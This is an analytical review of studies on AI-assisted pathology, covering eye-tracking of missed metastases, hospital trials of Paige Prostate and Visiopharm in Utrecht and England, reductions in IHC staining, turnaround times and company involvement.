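Eye tracking can show whether a pathologist missed a tumour by never looking at it or by misjudging it. Thai, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images*, recorded the eye movements of ten pathologists, three of them residents, as they read 60 lymph node slides without AI. On average, the readers missed the metastases on 46.1% of the 45 slides that had them. In 67.5% of these misses, their eyes never settled on the tumour. In another 11.7% they glanced at it, and in 20.4% they examined it and decided it was benign.

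This directly supports the idea, suggested by the CAMELYON16 results, that pathologists mostly miss small deposits because they don't notice them. It also shows how an overlay could lower *b* without affecting anyone's judgement. In about 31% of all readings of positive slides, readers missed the tumour without looking at it, so they looked at it in about 69%. They diagnosed it in 54% of readings, or 78% of those in which they looked at it. If an overlay made them look at unmarked tumour a third less often, they would look at it 46% of the time and detect it 36% of the time (0.46 × 0.78).

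These percentages depend on the accuracy of the eye tracker. *PathoGaze1.0* (Thai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which includes a second experiment run a year later. Readers sat without a chin rest, as they would at work, and in five recording sessions the tracker's error exceeded the recommended limit. The tracker could therefore have recorded some glances at a small tumour as falling outside it. Readers had no time limit but averaged only about a minute per slide, much like the CAMELYON16 panel. They also found a share of micrometastases similar to the panel's, 41% in the first experiment and 49% in the second.

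There seem to be no comparable recordings of pathologists reading with an overlay. Thai and colleagues list 12 earlier datasets of pathologists' gaze, none designed to test how AI marks change the search. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope*, a 2026 paper, still describes measuring such changes as a possible use of recordings of pathologists' activity. Researchers have made such measurements in mammography. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that readers' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues found that median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%.

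Those results may not carry over to pathology, since a magnified slide, unlike a mammogram, does not fit on a screen. The direction of the effect may also vary with the task. In a chest X-ray pilot, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers' gaze covered more of the lungs when they were shown marks.

The closest evidence from pathology comes from recorded screen movements. The tool in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* lets users jump between areas that the AI recommends for counting dividing cells. With the tool, participants moved sideways across a slide a median of once, compared with 95 times without it, and zoomed 6 times, compared with 37. They otherwise moved by selecting recommendations, so the AI largely determined where they looked.

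That was partly an improvement. On one slide, three participants working without the tool all skipped a piece of tissue with many dividing cells. The researchers show the paths of three participants who used the tool, and two of them examined that tissue. But the researchers calculated the AI's sensitivity only within the areas that participants visited, so the figure doesn't cover dividing cells in tissue that the AI never recommended. A partial search also matters less when counting mitoses than when looking for metastases, because the pathologist needs to find one area with many dividing cells, not every dividing cell.

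### Rapid Assisted Visual Search

Some software explicitly builds the partial search into the workflow. *Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) describes a tool that pathologists used on lymph nodes from patients with bowel cancer. According to *AI can help doctors work faster* (Söderlund Leifler, 2022), the pathologist first gets an overview of the tissue, and the AI then presents several suspicious areas. If the pathologist sees no cancer in them, the sample counts as free of cancer. The pathologist can ignore the suggestions at any point and examine all the tissue in the usual way.

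Lindvall and Lundström tested the tool with six pathologists and report that it saved time while maintaining quality. As with LYNA, how far that result applies to unmarked lesions depends on how many of them the test slides contained.

If a pathologist follows the procedure and looks only at the suggested areas, *b* is close to zero for any deposit too small to see in the overview, and the formula reduces to *s* × *a*. With *a* at 0.95, the software would have to suggest about 87% of micrometastases to match the 83% that LYNA's readers found unaided. The pathologist would find 90% of micrometastases if the software suggested 95% of them, and 76% if it suggested 80%.

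Pathologists can still examine all the tissue, which is meant as a safeguard, but this safeguard may weaken as they use the tool more. According to Söderlund Leifler, most users begin by looking at the AI's suggestions and ignoring them, then gain confidence and rely on them more. Their confidence would come mainly from areas they had checked. The tool can also learn from pathologists' corrections, but they can't correct an omission in tissue that nobody has examined.

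### What a full search would cost

*Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* points out that pathologists who look only where the AI suggests will miss whatever it overlooked. The obvious remedy is to require them to examine all the tissue, marked or not, but the paper adds that the AI would then hardly reduce their work. With LYNA, a full search would lose most of the estimated time saving.

Whether the rule is worth that price depends heavily on *s*. Take 1,000 slides, of which 750 are negative and 75 have micrometastases. LYNA saved 26 seconds per negative slide, so giving up the saving would cost about 5.4 hours. Assume that this time buys a full search, which raises *b* from 0.40 to 0.83:

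| Share of micrometastases marked | Unmarked | Extra ones found by a full search | Time per extra one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.75 | 1.6 | 3.4 hours |
| 80% | 15 | 6.5 | 50 minutes |

The values of *b* are guesses, and some of the 26 seconds saved may have come from quicker decisions rather than less searching. But the comparison suggests that a full search matters most when software is new to a laboratory, before anyone has measured how much it misses there.

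The NaviPath researchers suggest a less demanding compromise, in which the pathologist looks over the whole image and forms an impression before seeing the AI's output. This should catch large unmarked tumours but would help less with micrometastases, which are hard to see at low magnification. Routine IHC on nodes that look clear would find many of the small deposits even if the pathologist had searched poorly, but it brings back the expense that the software might have saved.

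A rule to examine everything is also hard to enforce unless the viewing software records what the pathologist has seen. The software could log which tissue appeared on the screen at a useful magnification and highlight the rest before the pathologist signs off. This would prevent misses where the tumour never came into view. It could not ensure that the pathologist looked at the right part of the screen, and in the eye-tracking study about a third of the misses happened after the reader had looked at the tumour.

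## Studies in working hospitals

A pathologist in a reader study usually has one H&E slide per case, no extra stains and no colleague to ask, and the diagnosis doesn't affect anyone's treatment. In a hospital, the same pathologist has all the patient's slides, can order immunohistochemistry (IHC) or show a doubtful area to a colleague, and sees cancer at its ordinary rate. The additional slides, IHC and second opinions can catch mistakes, which leaves fewer for an overlay to correct. An overlay might also reduce the number of stains and second opinions needed, an effect most reader studies can't measure.

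Hospital studies are harder to design. A patient can't wait several weeks for the pathologist to forget the slides and read them again, so researchers have to compare different patients or use a second read. They also need a reference standard for cases that nobody has diagnosed before. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, from the university hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands, describes this as a major challenge. A laboratory that orders IHC whenever a slide looks clear already has a check for missed tumour, but grading has no similar check.

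### Alternating fortnights and successive phases

The Utrecht team's trial, CONFIDENT-B, tested the Visiopharm tool on breast cancer sentinel nodes from September 2022 to May 2023. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases in sentinel lymph nodes* (2024) reports the results. Five breast pathologists took part, and four used the tool. The trial alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without it, because the pathologists thought switching from case to case would be impractical in a busy laboratory. The AI arm had 100 specimens, and the arm without AI had 90. Each specimen included all the sentinel nodes from one side of a patient's body, about nine H&E slides on average. In both arms, the pathologists ordered IHC whenever they saw no tumour on H&E.

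The two arms alternated by week, so they had a similar mix of pathologists, but their patients differed. In the AI arm, 75% of specimens had no metastases, compared with 62% in the other arm, and 4 specimens had macrometastases, compared with 13. A fair comparison must therefore account for the size of the metastases.

The largest hospital study, Articulate Pro, tested Paige Prostate at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), it covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI. A case was one patient's set of biopsies, and every pathologist specialised in urological pathology. This version of the software could show Gleason patterns as well as the most suspicious spot. The researchers introduced it in four phases:

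1. Baseline: pathologists diagnosed 564 cases without AI.
2. Pilot: they practised on 48 cases.
3. Second read: they diagnosed 397 cases without AI, then saw its output and could revise.
4. Concurrent read: they diagnosed 604 cases with the AI output available from the start.

The third hospital completed only 11 second reads because the extra reviews and data entry took too long, so the results for the second-read phase cover 386 cases at the other two hospitals. The researchers used that phase to measure the effect on diagnoses, and compared the concurrent phase with the baseline to measure the effect on stains and turnaround.

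### Why sensitivity looked so low in Utrecht

Pathologists in CONFIDENT-B found 55.9% of the specimens with metastases on H&E without AI and 60.0% with it. The small overall difference hides larger ones:

| Largest deposit | Found on H&E without AI | Found on H&E with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 |
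| All | 19 of 34 (55.9%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |

The AI arm had fewer of the large deposits that pathologists rarely miss. If its mix of sizes had matched the other arm's and its detection rate at each size had stayed the same, sensitivity with AI would have been about 77%. But the numbers are small, and the difference for micrometastases alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Both overall figures are much lower than those in most reader studies, partly because they include isolated tumour cells. Without these cells, sensitivity was 70% unaided and 86% with AI. The trial also checked more thoroughly for missed tumour, using IHC stains on neighbouring slices of tissue. These could reveal cells that were hard or impossible to see on the H&E slide, and such cells counted as misses. Pathologists who know that a stain will follow also have less reason to keep searching a slide that looks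 clear. LYNA's readers, who found 83% of micrometastases unaided, had no later stain to rely on.

The trial could not measure false positives. When pathologists saw tumour on H&E, they did not order a stain to confirm it, so any false mark they accepted would have gone unnoticed. The researchers consider such errors very unlikely, citing an earlier study in which specialists using the same software made almost none. That result is reassuring for breast cancer, but the readers in the stomach cancer experiment accepted several false marks.

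### Second looks at prostate biopsies

In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists recorded a complete diagnosis, including any stains or second opinions, before they saw the AI output. If the output differed from their diagnosis on whether there was cancer, or on the highest Grade Group in the case, the pathologist had to order IHC or consult a colleague before issuing the report. Differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5 did not count because they seldom affect the choice of treatment.

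Pathologists reviewed 158 of the 386 cases, 142 because the rules required it and 16 by choice. They changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 cases (5.4% of the 386). Panels of pathologists and cancer doctors judged that five of these changes (1.3% of the 386 cases) could have affected treatment, or about one for every 32 reviews. With only five such changes, the true rate among all cases could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

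Of the 21 changes, 19 were to the grade, 12 upward and 7 downward. Three of these grade changes affected the patient's options. One man could now be monitored without treatment but chose treatment, another was no longer offered monitoring, and a third became more likely to be treated. The remaining two of the 21 changes were to cases first called benign. One became Grade Group 1 cancer, and the patient went on to monitoring. The other became atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), the borderline category between benign and cancer.

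The published list of changes suggests that the AI's grade often mattered less than the second opinion it prompted. The final grade matched the AI's in only 9 of the 19 cases. In two cases, the first pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3 and the AI 4, but the final grade was 2. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so sending 158 randomly chosen cases to colleagues would probably also have changed some grades. The study had no such comparison and can't show how many of the changes were improvements. The colleagues also knew the first pathologist's opinion and the AI's.

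Grades changed more often in a Dutch study, *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026). Three specialists at two hospitals assessed biopsies from 130 consecutive cases in the first half of 2025, first without AI and then with Paige Prostate. Their grade changed in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with tumour (16.5%). Of these changes, 11 were between Grade Groups 1 and 2, while the English study, Articulate Pro, had none between those groups. However, the Dutch researchers compared every entry, while the English researchers compared only the highest grade in each case.

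The Dutch researchers conclude that AI may make patient management more accurate, but they used the unaided diagnosis as the reference standard, so every change counts as an error. The study shows that AI influences grades but doesn't show that it improves them.

### The stain that waited for the AI

The one cancer added in Articulate Pro's second-read phase is a doubtful example of AI finding what a pathologist missed. The pathologist had already seen the tiny suspicious area and thought it was probably benign, but was considering IHC to make sure. Knowing that the AI output was coming, the pathologist recorded the case as benign without ordering the stain and expected the software to flag the area, which it did. IHC then supported a diagnosis of Grade Group 1 cancer.

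The researchers report that the pathologist would have requested IHC even without the AI. If so, the software did not detect a cancer that ordinary practice would have missed. Without this case, the study has 20 changes, four of them with possible effects on treatment, and no additional cancers detected.

The case also shows a risk in second reads. If the software had not flagged the area, the pathologist might have taken this to confirm that it was benign and never ordered the stain. Pathologists record a diagnosis first to keep their judgement independent, but in this case expecting AI help had already changed the pathologist's judgement.

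### Why the hospital gain was smaller

*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes a reader study of Paige Prostate in which sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with AI. The gain in Articulate Pro was far smaller. Of the 321 second-read cases that ended with a diagnosis of cancer or ASAP, the pathologists had recognised 319 (99.4%) before they saw the AI output.

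The hospital pathologists were all specialists, and they could order IHC before making a diagnosis. They also diagnosed whole cases instead of single slides, and the FDA had expected whole-case diagnosis to reduce the benefit of the AI.

However, the 99.4% is not a true sensitivity, because Articulate Pro's reference standard was the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made after seeing the AI output. A cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed would count as a correctly diagnosed benign case. The study therefore can't show how many cancers remained undetected, or how well pathologists searched tissue that the software left unmarked.

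### How far to trust a clear result

At the end of the study, 8 of the 11 pathologists answered a survey. The function they ranked most useful was supporting a benign diagnosis when the AI flagged nothing. All eight were confident that most such cases would prove benign or at most contain a precancerous change, and agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious areas.

The negative predictive value measures how far such confidence is justified. It is the share of unflagged cases whose final diagnosis was benign:

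| Phase and site | Cases with no flag | Final diagnosis ASAP | Final diagnosis cancer | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second read, site A | 30 | 7 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Second read, site B | 24 | 2 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Concurrent, site A | 62 | 2 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Concurrent, site B | 28 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Concurrent, site C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 86.7% |

(The researchers labelled the hospitals A, B and C in random order to keep them anonymous.)

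Across all five rows, 17 of 174 unflagged cases were false negatives, of which 15 were ASAP and two were cancer. Pathologists often disagree about ASAP, and the software's developers did not train it to recognise ASAP as a separate category. The survey answers fit the results reasonably well on whether the AI missed definite cancer, but not on whether unflagged cases were free of anything suspicious. The two missed cancers did no harm because the pathologists had diagnosed them before seeing the AI output. A concurrent read would not have provided that protection.

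Earlier results were more favourable. In 2021, *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* reported a negative predictive value of 100% for the software in 100 consecutive patients, with a lower confidence limit of 91%. Part of the difference may come from the share of patients with disease. In Articulate Pro's second-read phase, 83% of cases were cancer or ASAP, so even a low miss rate produced many misses relative to the few benign cases. If the software had performed equally well with half the cases positive, its negative predictive value would have been about 95% instead of 80%.

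The software also seemed to raise fewer false alarms in the concurrent phase. At site A, the same software had a specificity of 59% in the second-read phase and 90% in the concurrent phase. The researchers think the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason, but the confidence intervals (42% to 74% and 80% to 96%) do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

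Pathologists who saw a flag from the start may have been more willing to call the tissue suspicious. Their diagnosis would then agree with the software, and a false alarm would count as a correct detection. If they had done this often, the share of positive diagnoses at site A should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 84% to 80%. A different mix of patients could also explain the change. An independent review of some cases would have helped settle the question, but the researchers did not use an expert panel because they wanted to avoid delaying reports.

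### Fewer extra stains

Hospitals in all the studies that measured IHC use reported a reduction. In Articulate Pro, the share of cases with an IHC request fell at every site:

| Site | IHC, baseline → AI | Mean turnaround, baseline → AI | Adjusted change in turnaround (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% → 24.1% | 163.4 → 130.6 h | −30.1 h (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| B | 25.7% → 14.0% | 134.4 → 140.1 h | +6.4 h (−7.8 to +20.6) |
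| C | 40.0% → 20.7% | 302.7 → 274.3 h | −28.9 h (−61.1 to +3.4) |

The reductions in IHC were statistically significant at all three sites after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Only one of the eight pathologists in the survey agreed that AI might reduce IHC requests, so their expectations probably did not cause the result.

In *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (2025), Deman, Broeckx and colleagues found a similar effect in Antwerp with Ibex's Galen Prostate. They compared 528 prostate cases from 2023 with 526 from 2024, after the laboratory had introduced the software. The average number of IHC slides per case fell by about a quarter, from 2.98 to 2.26 in the first three months and from 2.89 to 2.13 in the rest of the year. The study had no outside funding, so company involvement is less likely to explain the reductions elsewhere.

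In *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report on CONFIDENT-P, the prostate counterpart to CONFIDENT-B. The trial included 82 patients in Utrecht, again alternating between arms every two weeks. Among patients with cancer, the risk of needing IHC was 45% lower in the AI arm. The saving was €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each. However, pathologists in the control arm used both H&E and IHC, while those in the AI arm looked at H&E first and requested IHC only as needed or when they saw no cancer. Some of the saving could therefore come from the new ordering rule, which a laboratory could adopt without AI.

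Articulate Pro and the Antwerp study avoid this problem because pathologists could order stains as needed in both periods. But both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in practice could have contributed. Neither study checked whether the stains that pathologists no longer ordered would have changed any diagnoses.

Even so, these hospital results are better evidence than an earlier reader experiment in which four pathologists requested fewer stains with Paige Prostate. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* points out that those readers knew every slide had needed IHC at the original diagnosis. They could also see the stains they requested in the unaided round, so they might have remembered the answers when they later read the same slides with AI.

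### What the Utrecht saving was worth

The main result of CONFIDENT-B was also a reduction in IHC, but only among specimens with metastases. Pathologists missed the metastases on H&E, and so needed IHC to find them, in 44% of these specimens without AI and 40% with it. After adjustment for deposit size, this risk was 32% lower with AI (p = 0.020). The reduction does not apply to total IHC use. Pathologists saw no tumour on H&E, and so needed IHC, in 85 of the 100 specimens they read with AI and 71 of the 90 they read without it. The share was slightly larger with AI because that arm had more specimens without metastases.

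Across both arms, 154 specimens had IHC, which revealed metastases in only 25. Under the trial's safety rule, the other 129 would have needed IHC however well the software performed, so they limit what the software can save.

The researchers estimated a saving of about €3,000 by comparing the €33,275 spent on stains with a projected €36,450 without AI. The projection assumes nine stains per specimen, but the specimens that had IHC averaged slightly fewer. At nine stains each, staining them would have cost €34,650, which reduces the saving to about €1,800. The estimate also excludes the price of the software. The researchers mention €1 to €3 per image as a reasonable price, so for the roughly 945 slides in the AI arm, the software could have cost between €945 and €2,835, which at the upper end is more than the adjusted saving.

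The researchers propose dropping the safety rule. A laboratory would use AI in every case and, when a case looks clear, order IHC only for patients who had drug treatment before surgery, because isolated tumour cells affect treatment only in that group. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the rule stays.

AI-assisted pathologists in the trial missed 2 of 10 micrometastases on H&E, and IHC caught both. At that rate, pathologists following the proposal would miss one or two per 100 specimens, though the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from ten cases. The researchers argue that the risk is acceptable, partly because IHC is not perfect either. Even with five H&E and five IHC slices from each block, pathologists examine only about 10% of the tissue.

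The saving also depends on when a laboratory orders IHC. Of 16 Dutch laboratories that answered a survey, 12 always ordered it before anyone looked at the H&E slides. Those 12 could avoid more stains than Utrecht, but only if they looked at the H&E slides first.

### Reading time and turnaround

The time saving in CONFIDENT-B was large but comes from only 27 measurements, 23 of them from one pathologist. A researcher sat beside the pathologists and timed them with a stopwatch. They took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. The specimens read with AI also had more slides, an average of 11.7 compared with 7.5, so the time per slide fell from roughly 49 seconds to 19.

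At that speed, the pathologists could hardly have studied every mark. The software produced an average of 10.5 false marks per slide, which would be about 123 on a specimen of 11.7 slides, or one every 1.8 seconds. This estimate is rough because the timed slides may have had fewer marks than average. The pathologists said they checked every mark unless they had already found an obvious metastasis, but one of them missed a micrometastasis that the software had outlined in its two lower-confidence colours. The researchers think the pathologist never reviewed that mark, and they recommend showing the marks in galleries sorted by colour.

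Pathologists may also have read quickly because IHC would show what they missed. The researchers warn that without this backup, pathologists might search H&E slides more carefully, so a laboratory that stopped ordering IHC could lose part of the time saving. In CONFIDENT-P, AI saved no time. The median was 139 seconds per H&E slide with AI and 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

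Articulate Pro measured turnaround instead, the time from a case's arrival in the laboratory to the final report. Turnaround fell by 30.1 hours at site A, which had the most cases and had built the AI into its laboratory system. That figure includes nights, weekends and waiting, so it does not mean 30 hours less work. The change at site C was similar in size but not statistically significant. Site B had no reduction, which the researchers suggest is because a second pathologist there routinely checks every case and reports are timed to be ready for treatment meetings.

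Fewer stains can explain only a small part of the 30-hour improvement at site A. The share of cases with IHC fell by about 15 percentage points. If a stain delays a report by one day, that drop would reduce average turnaround by 0.15 × 24 hours, or less than 4 hours. Explaining all 30 hours would require a delay of more than eight days per stain, which is longer than the average case took. Site B also used fewer stains without getting faster.

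AI could have saved time in other ways, for example by making pathologists more confident about difficult cases. All four pathologists at site A had shorter turnaround times with AI. But staffing, backlogs or scheduling could have changed between the two phases, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of such changes from that of the software.

Compared with the same months of 2023, average turnaround in Antwerp was about 7 hours longer in the first three months with AI and about 9 hours shorter in the rest of the year. Deman and colleagues attribute the initial rise partly to learning, but early 2023 was also unusually fast because more prostate specialists were on site. In 2023, before the laboratory had AI, average turnaround was about 10 hours longer in the last nine months than in the first three, so ordinary variation was as large as the reported benefit.

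### Company involvement and wider claims

Paige supplied the software for Articulate Pro and helped to design the study and write the paper. One co-author worked for Paige, and another had worked there during the study. Public money funded the research, and according to the paper, Paige took no part in the analysis. The study's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), classifies it as an evaluation of a health service, not a clinical trial. The entry dates from August 2022, four months after the enrolment start date it lists.

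Paige was also involved in the Utrecht research. ISRCTN's *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence assistance in pathology workflow* lists the company and a Dutch foundation as funders of the CONFIDENT trials. *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology, discloses that Flach's institution received research funding from Paige.

The public account of Articulate Pro is more positive than the study's data. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* credits the technology with identifying suspicious areas that were difficult to spot, but the pathologist had already seen the only added cancer. It also describes faster reporting in "some centres", although the reduction in reporting time was statistically significant at only one. The claim of safety is reasonable in that the study found no harm,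 but missed cancers would be hardest to notice in the concurrent phase, when no expert panel reviewed the diagnoses and only site B routinely had a second pathologist check every case.

The researchers also estimate that AI could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year across the UK. They applied the 5.4% rate of changed reports to all prostate biopsies and counted every change as an improvement. At the 1.3% rate for changes that could affect treatment, the number would be about 900 to 1,300. The true number could be higher, because most British prostate biopsies go to pathologists who don't specialise in them and may benefit more from AI.
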